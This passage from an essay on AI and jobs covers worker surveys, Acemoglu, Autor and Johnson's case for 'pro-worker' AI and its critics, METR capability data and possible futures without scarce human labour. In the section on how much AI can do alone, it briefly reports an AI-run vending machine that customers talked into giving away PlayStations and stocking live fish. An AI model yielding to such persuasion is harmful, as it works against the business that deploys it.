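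| Gallup, February 2026 | American workers | Likely to lose their role to technology within five years | 18%, up from 15% in 2025 |
| Pew Research Center, October 2024 | 5,273 employed American adults | AI at work will bring them more job opportunities in the long run | 6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | American employees | Effect of AI on employment at their firm over three years | +0.5% on average |

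In the Boston Fed survey, 60 per cent expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry, six times the share who feared for their own job. In a late 2025 survey by the American nonprofit Jobs for the Future (2026), more workers called AI a net negative than a net positive for finding jobs, building wealth and quality of life. They had been more positive a year earlier.

In Hartley and colleagues' survey, people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent among those who didn't. This is partly because AI users tend to work in more exposed occupations. But even among similar people in the same broad occupation, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming or technical design, and the less fearful to use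 it for writing.

The Boston Fed's results suggest that it also matters whether people feel they benefit. About 6 per cent of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive feared losing their job, compared with 21 per cent of those who neither agreed nor disagreed. Workers who strongly agreed were also the most likely to plan to ask for a raise, but they made up only 6 per cent of all workers.

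### Why the gains do not reassure people

One explanation is that each person gains a little from AI while a few stand to lose a lot. The median user values AI at about $11.50 a month, or roughly $275 over two years. A worker on $60,000 a year who sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to AI in that time, and expects to lose half a year's pay if it happens, would have an expected loss of $6,000. That is more than even the average user's two-year surplus of about $3,000.

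This explanation fits the numbers only partly, because the gains are uneven. Regular users value AI far more than occasional users do, so the people who gain the most as consumers are often the ones who fear most for their jobs. These people must have noticed what AI does for them.

People may also notice lost pay but overlook gains that come through lower prices. Overall consumer prices rose by about 3.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so hardly anyone would notice that AI had made a translation or a tax return cheaper. This could help explain the gloomy answers about wealth and quality of life, but not why greater use of AI is associated with greater fear of losing a job.

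People's estimates of the risk to jobs look too high so far, though they may still prove right. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 per cent over three years. That is a net figure, so it is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent chance that workers report, but the gap is large. Managers have overestimated job cuts too. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, about twice the share who reported a year later that it had.

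Workers may still be right about the direction. In a May survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), more than half of workers said entry-level workers were most at risk of losing opportunities to AI, which matches the payroll evidence on young people. Workers who use AI every day see what it can do before their employers have reorganised around it, and the models have improved a lot since the executives gave their forecasts. The workers made their two-year forecasts in March 2026, so nobody can check them until March 2028.

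## The proposal to build AI that makes expertise more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by letting workers do more than they could before. They think AI could often do this, although many workers expect companies to use it mainly to replace people. They argue that governments should encourage pro-worker AI because developers and employers have too little reason to pursue it themselves.

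### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies by what they do to the tasks in a job, mostly with examples from electrical work:

| Kind | What it does | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
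| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do tasks that used to need someone else's expertise | Blood-oxygen meter that replaces a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Could rise or fall |
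| New-task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Rises |

All five usually raise output per worker, and many real tools combine several of them. Levelling, as used here, can bring in newcomers from other occupations as well as narrow the performance gap between colleagues.

Acemoglu and colleagues say only technology that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers. With the first two kinds, the price of the work may fall faster than output rises, as it did for the illustrators when demand was weak. Automation hurts workers most when it takes over the expert part of a job. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including in their 2023 strike, because it could take over the storytelling. Levelling helps newcomers but may hurt people who already do the work. When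 a task is new, no one's existing pay depends on it, and the people who learn it first have a scarce skill.

History partly supports this view. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues credit new tasks with sustaining labour's share of income for most of the twentieth century, despite constant automation. But after 1980 new work appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so it did little for clerks and factory workers without degrees. New jobs may also need little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and they paid poorly because almost anyone could learn them.

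### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Certification requires vocational training or supervised experience, followed by federal exams. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that would each affect these mechanics differently.

The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. If regulators allowed it, almost anyone who could handle basic tools could do the job, and pay would fall even if airlines hired more people. Delta Air Lines employs about 9,600 mechanics. If they all earned $79,000 and the tool cut that to $50,000, Delta would save about $278 million a year, all of it from mechanics' pay, before counting any gain from faster repairs. Competition might lead Delta to pass some of those savings on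 to passengers.

The AMT Assistant is for trained mechanics. It analyses their photographs and test data, suggests what to check next, fills in the paperwork and provides practice cases. Airlines get better diagnoses and cheaper repairs. Junior mechanics become skilled sooner and can take on harder work, which should raise their pay. Senior mechanics can tackle rarer faults, but they also face more competition, so their pay could rise or fall.

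AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers take nobody's job, and space companies badly need them. Airlines may have to pay more to keep their mechanics. But in a few years the first spacecraft mechanics will be established workers, and a better version of the tool would bring in competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this and are not worried by it.

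The electrical company Schneider Electric uses a real tool similar to the AMT Assistant. Engineers with graduate degrees used to go through sensor data from clients' factories and write maintenance reports by hand. An AI system now summarises the data and drafts the recommendations, which the engineers correct. This has reportedly halved the time a report takes. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the system to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. Quicker reports could also reduce the number of engineers the company needs.

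### Why companies might prefer automation

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not want pro-worker tools, even if the tools make workers more productive. The clearest concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because a successful product depends on what they know. Suppose such a worker produces $500 of output a day and earns $300, while other employers would pay $200. A machine lowers output to $470 but makes the worker easy to replace. If the firm can then cut the wage to $200, its daily profit rises from $200 to $270, before the cost of the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of extra pay.

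Developers also have reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups design products that those companies might use or buy. Many researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human abilities. Anyone who expects AGI soon has little reason to spend years on tools for human experts.

These explanations are plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative figures show how much AI development goes into automation, so nobody can say how large the bias is. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that most of their proposals are not tied to a particular market failure, as a tax on fossil fuels is tied to pollution.

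The nine proposals rely heavily on the government as a buyer. Public insurance paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion Americans spent on health care in 2023, so public programmes could favour AI that supports nurses. Public schools could do the same for teachers. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in under a decade. This shows that public money can speed up adoption, but not that officials can tell which tools will make expertise more valuable.

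The tax proposal answers Gans's complaint better. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, American taxes fall more heavily on hiring people than on buying software. If a job costs $100 in wages or $110 in software, a 25 per cent tax on wages alone raises the cost of hiring to $125, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax. Taxing both equally would remove that incentive.

Other proposals include research grants, prize competitions, stronger antitrust enforcement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and legal rights for people whose work trains it. Such rights might have let the best call-centre agents charge for the chats that trained the assistant. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers?*, Acemoglu also proposed a tax on digital advertising and a market where experts could sell data they create.

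### Autor's earlier hope for the middle class

Acemoglu and colleagues also want looser licensing rules, so that nurse practitioners with good tools can do some of the work reserved for doctors. Autor had centred a more hopeful argument on this kind of change in 2024. According to Quartz, he argued that AI could restore some of the middle-class work that people without degrees had lost to computers. With some training and AI's help, more of them could make decisions now left to professionals. AI might "temper the monopoly power that doctors hold over medical care", and lower the cost of health care, education and legal advice.

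The 2026 paper still describes these benefits but no longer presents them as clearly good for workers, because most of what Autor described is expertise levelling. A nurse practitioner who takes over routine diagnosis earns more, while a doctor may earn less unless there are enough complicated cases to replace that work. The paper also warns that a tool anyone could use without training would make labour a commodity. Autor's hope therefore depends on tools that still require training and on enough harder work for the experts whose old tasks have become easier.

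### What newcomers and customers gain

Gans objects that education also spreads expertise more evenly. When schools taught everyone to read, people who already could lost an advantage, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling is bad for workers. He also sees a contradiction in asking a technology to spread abilities while keeping them scarce enough to be valuable.

In the garage example, whether the AI assistant produces a net gain depends on whether customers are counted. The assistant doubles the number of people able to diagnose faults, which cuts an adviser's weekly pay from $1,000 to about $707. The 20 original advisers together lose about $5,860 a week, while the 20 newcomers gain only about $140 between them. But customers gain about $8,280 a week from cheaper repairs, more than the workers lose. Blocking the assistant would therefore save the advisers less than it would cost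 customers and newcomers.

Slowing automation has similar drawbacks. Acemoglu and colleagues expect self-driving taxis, which could put drivers out of work, to become safer and more convenient than taxis with drivers. Taxing labour and software equally would discourage only automation that is profitable because software is taxed less. Taxing software more heavily than labour would also stop some automation that makes services cheaper or safer.

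Acemoglu and colleagues sometimes apply their categories inconsistently. A Chinese delivery platform gave riders with hearing loss a chatbot that handles phone calls to customers by converting text to speech and back. These riders' customer reviews had been worse than other riders', but the gap closed. The riders, who tend to work longer hours, then outperformed the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues call the chatbot pro-worker. It was plainly worth building, but it lets some riders do a task that others could already do, which looks more like levelling.

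### Predicting what a tool will do

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. Fertiliser makes farm workers more productive without automating their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet tellers kept their jobs because banks wanted more branches. The iPhone let customers bank from home, and tellers then lost jobs, even though it did not imitate them. Because the iPhone also created new work, such as designing apps, the example counts against the claim that technology that creates new tasks produces only winners.

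Even a single tool's effect can depend on the employer. American patent examiners use an AI search tool called More Like This, which finds documents similar to ones they have already marked as relevant. Their expertise becomes more useful if they spend the time saved on deeper comparisons, but it may not if the patent office hires fewer examiners instead. Acemoglu and colleagues concede much the same about an assistant that guides cleaners through their work, which they guess is technically little different from the app Amazon uses to monitor its delivery drivers.

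This is a serious problem for grants and prizes, because officials would have to judge a tool before knowing how employers will use it. It matters less for taxes and antitrust enforcement, which don't require anyone to classify tools. Tadepalli considers those policies coherent but thinks they are really ways of sharing the gains from AI, whatever kind companies build.

### How much can AI do alone?

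Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a partner than on its own because it makes too many mistakes. A stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible, but nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invents numbers. As an example of AI's mistakes, they describe an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish.

AI has improved quickly since the paper came out in February 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report new measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon on METR's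 largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 27 hours would become about 270 within a year, or nearly seven working weeks.

A model that fails half the time can still replace a lot of expert work if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to check a model's attempt at a 27-hour task, and has to redo half of the tasks from scratch. The average task then takes the programmer 15.5 hours, 43 per cent less than before. The AI saves time as long as checking takes less than 13.5 hours.

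Many expert tasks are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two leading models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

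The case for partnership therefore looks weak for much of software and stronger for work that depends on judgement or skilled hands, such as aircraft repair. In the July essay, Acemoglu predicted that AI would be able to replace less than 5 per cent of work within ten years. That prediction rests partly on AI's present unreliability, which is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast when capabilities are growing this fast. It also rests on how slowly organisations change, which METR does not measure.

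Partnerships may also be short-lived. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer could beat either one alone for a time, until computers became so good that the human added nothing. Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may be happening in customer service.

### If human work stops being scarce

Autor and Thompson describe two possible futures in which AI matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In the first, AI creates jobs that nobody can yet imagine, just as few farmers in 1900 could have imagined software engineers. People might direct AI systems or decide which problems the systems should solve. This new expertise would be valuable, but the people who had it would probably not be the ones who lost their old work.

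In the second, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and human labour loses all its scarcity value. Seafront land and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell unless enough buyers still wanted work done by a human. Workers now receive roughly 60 per cent of the value produced in industrialised economies, and Autor and Thompson worry about how people would get an income and a sense of purpose without work. They also doubt that democracy would survive if most citizens seemed to take from the economy without contributing, and think a crisis could come well before all human work disappeared. They are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still have jobs much like today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

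Tools that extend human expertise would do little for pay in the second future, so Autor and Thompson propose measures that could help in either. One is wage insurance, which would pay displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. An American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference, so someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 a year could receive $7,500 a year. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits, but wage insurance works only while there are new jobs to take.

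For a future without such jobs, Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in companies and machines from birth. At a 4 per cent return, replacing half of a $60,000 salary would take $750,000 per person, though capital might earn more in such an economy. Even if governments started now with newborns, ownership would take decades to spread. They add that these measures in rich countries would do nothing for most of the world's workers, who face the same risk.
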